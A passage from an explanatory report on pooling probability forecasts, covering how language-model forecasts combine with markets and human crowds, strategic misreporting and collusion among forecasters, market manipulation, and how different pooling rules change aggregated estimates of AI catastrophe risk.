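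Murphy got slightly better results by averaging the log odds of the runs instead of their probabilities. Douven found that averaging log odds did worse for pools of different models. On the clean questions, the ten commercial models scored 0.312 when their probabilities were averaged and 0.360 when their log odds were averaged. The results probably differ because averaging log odds gives more influence to forecasts near 0 and 1. Murphy's agent could search and had to keep its forecasts between 2% and 98%, while Douven's models answered from memory and were often confidently wrong.

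### Blending models with a market

Tao and colleagues collected 150 questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026. Every two days they recorded what four search services returned for each question. They later gave four language models the same results but not the market price. The table shows Brier scores for the 144 questions that had settled.

| Forecast | Last forecast on each question | All forecasts |
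|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four models | 0.219 | 0.224 |
| 50% models, 50% market | 0.189 | 0.205 |
| 20% models, 80% market | 0.179 | 0.200 |
| Market price alone | 0.176 | 0.199 |

The scores of the two blends are enough to work out D. For the last forecasts it is about 0.034, which means that the models' mean and the market price typically differed by 18 points. The gap in skill was 0.043, which is larger than D, so no positive weight on the models would have beaten the market, including weights that Tao and colleagues did not try. Over all forecasts, the gap and D were both about 0.025, so the best weight was close to zero.

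Combining the models with one another did not help either. Their mean scored 0.219 and their median 0.215, against 0.217 for the best single model. All four used the same search results, which probably made their errors more alike. When the models did much worse than the market, Tao and colleagues attribute nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models did not have as to evidence they misinterpreted. Changing the search service changed one model's score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst models. Pooling forecasts based on different searches may therefore be more useful than pooling different models that use the same pages, though Tao and colleagues did not test this.

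A blend of a model and a human crowd did beat both in a 2024 study by Danny Halawi and colleagues, from which Tao and colleagues took the 20% weight. A 20% weight helps only if the gap in skill is less than 80% of D, so Halawi's system must have been closer in skill to its crowd, relative to how much the two disagreed, than the models in ForecastGym were to the market.

A pooler can also give a model the market price and let it choose how far to depart from it. Murphy's agent was tested this way on 200 questions from markets and forecasting sites. It scored about 0.026, better than the 0.034 for the crowd forecasts alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two rival agents that were also given the crowd's forecast scored slightly worse than the crowd. On questions about data series such as share prices, where the baseline was only a base rate, Murphy's agent was significantly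 better, at about 0.139 against 0.174. In ForecastGym, Gemini 3.8 Flash moved its forecasts about halfway to the market price when given that price. This improved its score by 0.018, but the score was still 0.010 worse than the market's.

The results agree once the strength of the model's partner is taken into account. A model adds most when the alternative is a base rate or a thin crowd, and least when many traders have already priced in the news. Better models may change this less than one would expect. Jeddi and colleagues, cited by Peng and colleagues, found that more accurate models make forecasts more like those of human crowds. D therefore shrinks as the gap in skill shrinks.

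### Adding people to a stronger model

Language models sometimes forecast better than people. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), describes a contest to rank 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money they would raise. Everyone worked from the same anonymous 500-word summaries while the fundraising was still under way. The ranking by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking. The best of three investors with business-school training reached 0.45, and the pooled ranking of 346 managers reached 0.19.

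Combining the best investor with the best model gave 0.67, worse than the model alone. For two rankings with equal weight, the correlation of their average with the outcome is roughly

(ρ₁ + ρ₂) / √(2(1 + r))

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are their separate correlations with the outcome and r is their correlation with each other. The reported 0.67 implies an r of about 0.58. To beat 0.74, r would have had to be below about 0.29. Even with the best possible weights, the investor would have deserved only a few percent and added almost nothing, because most of what he got right was already in the model's ranking.

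Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74 and GPT-5 Mini scored 0.71. Combining them raised the score to 0.77, but with only 30 projects this gain was not significant. Larger combinations, including one of the top three models and one of all the forecasters, all did worse than Gemini alone.

Csaszar and colleagues conclude that choosing the best model beats averaging on this task, but they could identify the best model only after the fundraising had closed. In a second contest with 26 projects, the models' accuracy rankings correlated at 0.54 with their rankings in the first. Someone who has to choose a model in advance may therefore pick the wrong one.

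The best human forecast to combine with a model's also depends on what the forecast is for. The managers' pooled ranking was poor overall, but its top five projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's top five raised 50% as much. For an investor who only needs to find a few big successes, the managers' ranking would have been the better choice.

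## Strategic and adversarial forecasters

The pooling rules described so far assume that forecasters report what they believe. But a forecaster may care more about ranking first on a leaderboard, or about getting a pooled forecast that suits their employer, than about reporting their beliefs.

### Why contests reward exaggeration

Under a strictly proper score, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, but in a contest where only the top scorer wins a prize, misreporting can improve their chance of winning. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 91% instead, she wins if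 the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Her expected Brier score worsens only from 0.160 to 0.172.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0 or 1. This makes well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, and a pooler who extremizes their forecasts exaggerates them a second time. A pooler who knows about the exaggeration can correct for it and stay calibrated.

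Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on the data-science site Kaggle. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Contests can even lead forecasters who share the same belief to report different forecasts. Suppose three forecasters think that a quantity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest guess wins. If all three guess 0.5, each wins a third of the time, but one who switches to 0.49 while the others stay at 0.5 wins 49.5% of the time. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) finds the same kind of misreporting in contests over several events, even when the forecasters know that they all share the same belief.

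Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, proved that having many questions does not always make contestants honest, although many organisers assume it does. A forecaster who is far ahead gains by moving toward her rivals' forecasts. Suppose she knows that each of 21 independent events has a 70% chance, while her rivals always say 50%. If she reports 70%, she wins if at least 13 events happen, which has an 85% chance. If she reports 60%, she needs only 12, and her chance of winning rises to 93%. Monroe and colleagues also found a case in which two contestants stay close to their beliefs because each is sufficiently unsure about the other's forecasts and the outcomes.

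Exaggeration can make a plain average more accurate. In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013) modelled a contest to estimate a quantity, with each contestant holding one shared and one private piece of evidence. A plain average of honest forecasts gives too little weight to the private evidence. Contestants exaggerate that evidence, so the average of their strategic forecasts is more accurate, and exaggeration serves as a rough substitute for extremizing. Witkowski and colleagues reply that the extremized mean and the logit model consistently beat plain averaging in practice, and that such methods can take advantage of honest reports.

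### Contests that reward honesty

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can strictly reward honesty if the same forecasts and outcomes always produce the same winner. Such a contest has finitely many results, but a forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, so she can't always strictly prefer the honest one.

Their solution is a lottery called ELF. Let R be one minus the Brier score. With n forecasters, each wins the prize with probability

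1/n + (1/n) × (her R − the average R of the others)

These chances add up to 1. A forecaster controls only her own proper score in the formula, so honesty maximizes her chance of winning. The idea of measuring each person against the average of the others comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004). The table shows what the forecaster who believes 80% thinks her chance of winning is when her rival reports 90%.

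| Her report | Highest score wins | ELF |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50.5% |
| 91% | 80% | 49.9% |

Under ELF, honest reporting improves a forecaster's chance of winning only slightly, and the winner is almost random. With many independent questions, the organiser can hold one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning slowly approaches 100%. If every event had an 80% chance, she would need about 27,000 questions to win 95% of the time. She would need about 170 if both forecasters were honest and the highest total score won.

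Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, proposed a compromise in which each forecaster's chance of winning is proportional to e^(ηS), where S is her total score and η is a small number. Her chance then rises almost linearly with her score, so she never gains by reporting a probability far from her belief. The number of questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, whereas for ELF it grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters.

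In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no significant competition that has used either method, and that this is partly because organisers do not want to pick winners at random. They attribute the bad incentives to noisy outcomes. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who said 6% gets a terrible score. Their method instead scores each person against the average forecast of the most accurate other contestants, usually about the top 5%.

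Srinivasan and colleagues tested their method on a 2023 contest with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, and on data from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In both, the new scores predicted people's accuracy on other questions better than ordinary scores did. They proved that honesty is an equilibrium, under certain assumptions, if the organiser can score people against the true probabilities, but they haven't proved that the method itself makes honest forecasting the best strategy.

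Luck affects who wins a tournament even when everyone is honest. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, found in simulations that the winner of a large tournament is less likely than one would expect to be among the most accurate forecasters. This is another reason to give weight to a group of high scorers instead of relying on the winner alone.

### Collusion

An organiser can avoid contest incentives by paying each forecaster according to her own score. But the forecasters can then profit as a group by misreporting. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example in which three experts believe that the chance of rain is 40%, 50% and 90%. If they agree to all report 60%, their total Brier score improves whether or not it rains.

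| Reports | Total if it rains | Total if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 50%, 90% | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 0.48 | 1.08 |

The gain is 0.14 whether or not the event happens, the sum of the squared differences between the experts' beliefs and their mean. The same term appears in the familiar decomposition of the crowd's error, but here the experts collect the benefit of averaging. They can divide the extra money so that each is better off. Any shared report between about 55% and 64% guarantees the group a profit, and every strictly proper scoring rule allows this kind of collusion whenever the experts disagree.

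The arithmetic mean of the reports is still 60%, but other rules give different results than they would have with honest reports. The median would have been 50% and the geometric mean of odds would have given 64.5%, but both now give 60%. The pooler also loses the information that the experts disagreed, and can't tell which of them deserves more weight in future.

With two experts, the remedy is to pay each her own score minus the other's. The payments then always sum to zero, so the two can't gain by colluding. Larger groups need a stronger version, because some experts could collude against the rest. Neyman and Roughgarden pay each of m experts her own score, minus (m − 1)² times the score of the others' average forecast, plus a multiple of the probability the others gave to what happened. Any coalition's total payment then depends only on the average of its reports, and changing that average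 lowers the payment for at least one outcome. In the rain example, the three experts would earn the same total by all reporting 60% as by reporting honestly.

*Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (2025) explains that paying people for how much they improve the pool conflicts with truthful payment rules under which one person's better score never raises another person's pay. Contribution weights like those of Budescu and Chen are therefore safer for pooling forecasts than for paying forecasters.

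### How far one person can move ten

None of these payment schemes deters someone who wants to change the pooled forecast and doesn't care about his score. His influence depends on the pooling rule. In the table, nine people give the same forecast and the tenth gives a very different one.

| Nine forecasts | Tenth forecast | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
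| 10% | 0.0001% | 9.0% | 3.4% | 10% |
| 10% | 99% | 18.9% | 18.0% | 10% |
| 10% | 99.9999% | 19.0% | 35.5% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 9.1% | 0.25% | 0.1% |

With ten forecasters, each person can move the arithmetic mean by at most 10 percentage points. This protects well against someone who wants to lower a 10% forecast, since even a zero only reduces it to 9%, but poorly against someone who gives a high forecast for a rare event. In the last row, one person multiplies the group's estimate by 91.

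When forecasts are combined with the geometric mean of odds, one forecaster can push the result as close to 0 or 1 as he likes. He could lower the first panel's forecast to 1% by reporting a probability of about 4 in a trillion. Forecasters without malicious intent may also exaggerate. Someone who sincerely believes 5% and wants the group's forecast to match has to report about 1 in 16,000.

The median stays the same in every row because the other nine forecasters agree. Suppose instead that five people say 5%, five say 50%, and an eleventh joins. The eleventh can set the median anywhere from 5% to 50% but can move the arithmetic mean only between 25% and 34%.

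### Trimming, caps and reputation

Trimming one forecast from each end removes a lone extreme forecast, but if two people give extreme forecasts at the same end, one of them remains. If eight people say 10% and two say 0.0001%, the geometric mean of odds is 1.1%, and trimming raises it only to 2.5%. Trimming also discards the forecast of an insider who has good reason to say 0.0001%, because the formula has no information to distinguish him from a saboteur.

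A cap limits how extreme a forecast can be. With a floor of 1%, the tenth forecaster in the first row could lower the geometric mean of odds only to 8.0%. But the floor also raises every forecast below 1% to 1%, so forecasts of 1 in 200 and 1 in a million have the same effect on the pool. Caps therefore do the most harm on questions about rare disasters, where an expert may sincerely forecast 0.0001%, as happens in surveys about AI.

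Weights based on past accuracy let the pooler keep extreme forecasts from people with good track records. For example, the pooler can use the formula of Frongillo and colleagues as a weight. Suppose honest forecasters average a Brier score of 0.10 and a saboteur averages 0.50. If η is 0.5, then after 20 questions the saboteur has 1.8% of an honest forecaster's weight. But this method gives little weight to a newcomer with excellent information, and it can't stop a saboteur who forecasts honestly for 20 questions and then lies on the one he cares about.

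Frongillo and colleagues proved that, over many rounds, learning weights this way makes the chosen forecasts nearly as accurate as the best forecaster's actual beliefs, even if everyone distorts their reports to be chosen more often. The theorem assumes that forecasters want to be chosen, and it covers average accuracy, which a single lie hardly affects even when it changes a decision.

On a single question, the median of an odd panel always stays within the range of the honest forecasts if fewer than half the members act in bad faith. With three saboteurs among eleven people, it stays between the third and sixth lowest of the eight honest forecasts. A trimmed mean that drops three forecasts from each end also stays within the honest range. Saboteurs can still move the result within that range, so they can do more harm when honest forecasts differ widely. The worst-case rules for unknown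 information overlap don't protect against saboteurs, because they assume that experts report honestly.

### Many accounts, one person

Every such guarantee depends on the number of accounts, and one person may control several. Recency weighting makes it easier to manipulate a forecast this way. On Metaculus, 13 new accounts that agree could set the Community Prediction in a crowd of 100, if the site counted them all. Metaculus excludes declared bots by default, but that doesn't stop someone from running automated accounts under human names.

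Contests with open entry have a similar weakness. Someone with 32 accounts can enter every combination of 0% and 100% forecasts on five yes/no questions, and one of the accounts will get a perfect score.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) describes a benchmark that any AI forecasting agent can enter with an address on the Ethereum blockchain. Agents commit to their forecasts before the outcomes are known, so they can't change them afterwards. The benchmark uses proper scores instead of trading profits, because an agent can increase its profits by changing the size and timing of its bets. These rules protect each agent's record, but they don't show whether two agents have the same owner.

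### Manipulating prediction markets

In a prediction market, a manipulator has to pay to move the price. In the Good Judgment Project's automated market, if an event has a 10% chance and is correctly priced at $10, raising the price to $30 means buying about 340 Yes contracts for $6,300 in play money. Those contracts are worth about $3,400, so the manipulator expects to lose $2,900. An informed trader can expect to earn the same amount by pushing the price back.

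In *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (2009), Hanson and Oprea use a model to show that a manipulator can make prices more accurate. If other traders don't know which price he wants, his trades make it more profitable to be informed, so more people study the question. In an earlier laboratory experiment, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter paid some traders extra if the price ended up high. Those traders bid more, but the others allowed for this, and prices were about as accurate as without the payments.

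Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found the opposite in the laboratory. Well-funded manipulators who cared only about the price could ruin the market's forecasts and mislead people who relied on them. The two experiments are compatible if the outcome depends on how much money the manipulator has compared with the traders who oppose him.

Field evidence suggests that on many real markets hardly anyone opposes a manipulator. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold and recorded the prices every hour. The effects on prices faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. The bets were one-off shocks, so they may understate what someone could do by defending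 a false price day after day. Traders in this experiment could gain only play money by correcting a price, and Rasooly and Rozzi have planned a follow-up in real-money markets.

A manipulator can also do damage without moving the price. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which managers could base decisions on market prices. The managers relied on the prices too little when manipulators were present. Suspicion of manipulation also led them to choose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

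## What surveys of AI catastrophe yield under different pooling rules

Market payouts and contest prizes depend on outcomes, so they can't reward anyone for a good forecast of human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a substitute in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The tournament's results, and those of several surveys of AI researchers, show how much the choice of pooling rule matters when forecasters' probabilities differ by factors of thousands or more.

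### The 2022 tournament

The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. From June to October they gave probabilities and written reasons, and revised both in teams over four stages. For questions that will not resolve for decades, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for accurately predicting what other participants will forecast. It also gave prizes for good written reasons.

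The table shows the median forecasts for AI. Extinction means fewer than 5,000 people survive, and a catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts' median for extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only 8 times for 2100.

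People within each group disagreed far more than the two medians do. An independent analyst plotted the individual answers from the tournament's public data, which include 88 superforecasters, a few more than the institute counts as participants. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability, the highest estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. All but two of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between roughly 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Their forecasts for 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude.

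The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. One superforecaster wrote that the discussion had reached sharply diminishing returns within a couple of weeks, and that the organisers had spread it too thinly over 59 questions. Others blamed slow exchanges of written comments with strangers. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

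### Eight weeks of argument

The institute then held a smaller, more intensive debate on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts.

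Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get more attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

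Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5.

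The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

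### Surveys of researchers and other groups

AI Impacts asks researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline and covers more than extinction, so the answers can't be pooled with the tournament's. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 2023 figures in the table come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that asked people a similar question before they attended an event at Harvard.

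| Group | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential-risk work, February 2026 (by 2100) | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The 2023 survey's mean is more than three times its median, although both summarise the same 1,321 answers. The mean depends heavily on the more worried respondents. In the latest survey, AI Impacts combined three versions of the question and found a mean of 18.2%, with 49% of respondents giving a probability below 10%. Those respondents contributed at most 4.9 percentage points of the mean, so the other 51% contributed at least 13.3.

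In the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The panel used the tournament's definition of catastrophe, and its two medians are close to the tournament's 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. The two tournament groups may therefore have differed partly because they expected different speeds of progress. The superforecasters' extinction forecast supports this explanation, since it more than quadrupled when they assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070.

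Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question five times each. Their median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their estimates were between 3.5% and 15.8%. Any reasonable pooling rule would give about 10% for these estimates. But the models probably learned from much the same public debate, including reports of earlier surveys, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right.

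### Four rules and a zero

Suppose five forecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 3%, 0.4%, 0.001% and 0.00001%. The table shows the pooled forecast for all five, for the first four, and for all five if the last one says 0% instead.

| Rule | Whole panel | Without the last person | Last person says zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.7% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 1.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
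| Median | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.04% | 0.34% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean is 63 times the geometric mean of odds. Leaving out the last person raises the geometric mean of odds eightfold. It also raises the median fourfold, because the middle of the panel now falls between the forecasts of 0.4% and 3%.

Raising the lowest forecasts to a floor keeps the geometric mean of odds from being zero, but the choice of floor largely determines the result. For this panel, the geometric mean of odds is 0.27% with a floor of 0.01% and 2.0% with a floor of 1%, the two floors that researchers used on the geopolitical tournaments.

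One tiny forecast matters less in a larger crowd. If one of 88 forecasters moves from 1 in 100 to 1 in a trillion, the geometric mean of odds falls by only 23%. But several zeros can still change the result a lot, depending on what number replaces them. The analyst who plotted the tournament data replaced each zero with 1 in a quadrillion so that it would fit on the chart. If five of the 88 superforecasters had said zero, using that number instead of 1 in a million would divide the geometric mean of odds by 3.2.

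The ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean grows quickly with the spread of the forecasts. If the forecasts are small and their logarithms follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the ratio is about e^(s²/2). It is about 1.8 when two thirds of the forecasters are within a factor of 3 of the median, and about 14 when two thirds are within a factor of 10.

The adversarial collaboration shows how much depends on the question. The table pools the two groups' final medians.

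| Question | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (0.12% and 20%) | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Broader set of bad outcomes within 1,000 years (30% and 40%) | 35.0% | 34.8% |

The median is no safer when a group is split into two camps. If everyone in the collaboration had held their own group's median view, the median of all 22 people would have been 10.1%, halfway between the two camps. Adding one sceptic would have moved it to 0.12%, and adding one concerned participant would have moved it to 20%, so the result would have depended on who was invited.

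The result also depends on whether forecasts are pooled for each step of an argument or for its conclusion. In May 2023 the company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review a report in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the path to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. The superforecasters' pooled probabilities for the steps were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, each assuming the earlier steps. These multiply to 0.2%, but the superforecasters' pooled probability for the whole chain was 1%. Carlsmith's own estimate was 5%.

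### Evidence or rival models

As in the example of the outsider and the insider, the geometric mean of odds suits forecasters who have comparable evidence, and the arithmetic mean of probabilities suits forecasters who have rival models when the pooler doesn't know which model is right.

The adversarial collaboration fits the second description better. After eight weeks the two groups had heard each other's evidence, but Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups still started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Someone who thinks each group is equally likely to have the right model should use the arithmetic mean of their forecasts, 10.1%.

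The arithmetic mean also suits decisions based on expected value. Suppose a government can pay for a measure that would remove a tenth of the risk, and the measure is worth its price if the risk is above 1%. The expected benefit is proportional to the probability, so averaging the five forecasters' expected benefits gives the same result as using their mean forecast, 2.7%. The government would buy the measure if it used the mean, but not if it used the median, 0.4%, or the geometric mean of odds, 0.04%.

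This argument depends on treating every forecaster as equally likely to be right. The forecaster at 10% contributes 2 of the mean's 2.7 percentage points. If the government gave her view a 2% chance of being right instead of 20%, and divided the rest equally among the other four, the mean would be 1.0%, at the threshold. In an equally weighted panel of 88, one person who is certain of extinction keeps the mean above 1.1% whatever the others forecast. The mean's reliability depends on these weights, and there are no outcomes from which to estimate them.

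The geometric mean of odds has a different weakness, which is its sensitivity to the exact size of tiny probabilities. Moving from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million should take evidence a hundred times as strong, and it is hard to see what evidence about AI could justify such precision. A commenter on the tournament suggested that many people mean "possible, but extremely unlikely" and express this with very different numbers. If he is right, the geometric mean mostly averages arbitrary exponents, a problem the median avoids.

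One advocate of the geometric mean of odds as a default recommends the arithmetic mean instead for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and the median when a panel has badly calibrated outliers that the pooler can't remove. Estimates of AI catastrophe plausibly have both problems. A pooler can treat them separately by taking the median within each group, where much of the disagreement may be noise, and then the arithmetic mean of the group medians. For the tournament's forecasts of AI extinction by 2100, this gives 1.7%. The geometric mean of odds of the same two medians is 1.1%, so the rule used to combine the groups matters much less than the rule used within them. But the result depends on how the pooler defines the groups. Splitting the superforecasters into two groups, each with a median of 0.38%, would reduce it to 1.3%.

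### Extremizing without a reference point

Extremizing the five-person panel's geometric mean of odds by a factor of 1.5 gives 0.0009% if the reference probability is 50% and 0.09% if it is 0.01%. The two results differ by a factor of 100, and the first is below the unextremized forecast while the second is above it. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a base rate to use as the reference. The forecasters also don't share a starting point, since some reason from how rarely humanity faces extinction and others from what happens when a more capable species arrives.

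The tournament's participants also had less private evidence that extremizing could recover, because they read one another's reasons and worked from the same background material. That material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. Some participants suspected that these estimates had pulled people's forecasts toward them. If so, a pooled forecast reflects the earlier estimates as much as the participants' own judgment.

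We can't use the factors that worked in the geopolitical tournaments to judge whether a forecast of 1 in 10 million should be taken literally. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He thought the tournament's numbers might be too high or too low.

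### What the resolved questions showed

Some of the tournament's questions had near deadlines, and the 38 of 172 that had resolved by mid-2025 provide a limited track record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Members of the public did much worse.

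The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which favours anyone who predicts little change.

The groups differed most on AI, and both underestimated its progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

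| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results all reflect the same surprise about how fast language models improved, so they are not four independent reasons to give the experts more weight on AI risk. If they count as one question, the likelihood of the experts' forecasts is about 2.8 times that of the superforecasters' forecasts, and someone who had trusted the groups equally would give the experts 74% of the weight. The weighted arithmetic mean of the groups' extinction medians is then 2.3%, compared with 1.7% for equal weights. Multiplying the four probabilities in each column, which treats the results as independent, raises the ratio to 65 and the experts'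 weight to 98%.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and this made them more accurate only on AI.

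Weighting forecasters by track record shifts the pooled risk estimate in a consistent direction only if accuracy on short-run questions correlates with views about long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. Weighting individuals by their accuracy on the 38 questions would therefore shift the estimate in no consistent direction.

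Participants with the best reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted other people's forecasts, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Among superforecasters, the top fifth by this measure had a median of about 0.09% for AI extinction by 2100, about a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. Some evidence suggests that people with good reciprocal scores are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for events decades away. Someone could also score well by understanding the other participants without understanding AI.

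A pooler can still use coherence weights. One participant said that some people in the tournament had given an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is incoherent. Giving such forecasts less weight is easy to justify, but it would not settle the dispute between sceptics and concerned experts whose forecasts are coherent.

### Wording and selection

The institute asked members of the public for the chance that humanity will go extinct by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When the institute asked for odds instead and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell by a factor of about a million, to 1 in 15 million in one account and 1 in 30 million in another. Because the institute made both changes together, the experiment can't show whether the odds format or the examples mattered more.

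A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting on the institute's announcement, said the size of the format's effect had surprised the team. He expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. His expectation is plausible but untested. If the format lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only 100, their 3% would become 0.03%, a larger change than replacing the arithmetic mean of the two groups' medians with the geometric mean of odds.

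Subtler differences in wording can also cause problems. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an early result from its expert panel after a critic pointed out that it had mishandled a question asking people to predict others' answers, according to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Such predictions can look like ordinary forecasts in a table, but pooling the two mixes beliefs about the world with beliefs about the panel.

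Who answers a survey matters at least as much as how the answers are pooled. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement treats AI as a major threat, so its members probably gave higher estimates than other experts would have. Many experts also dropped out, which may have raised the estimates further if those who stayed were unusually open to the idea of extinction. The Harvard audience, whose median was ten times that of the researchers in 2023, had chosen to attend an event about AI risk.

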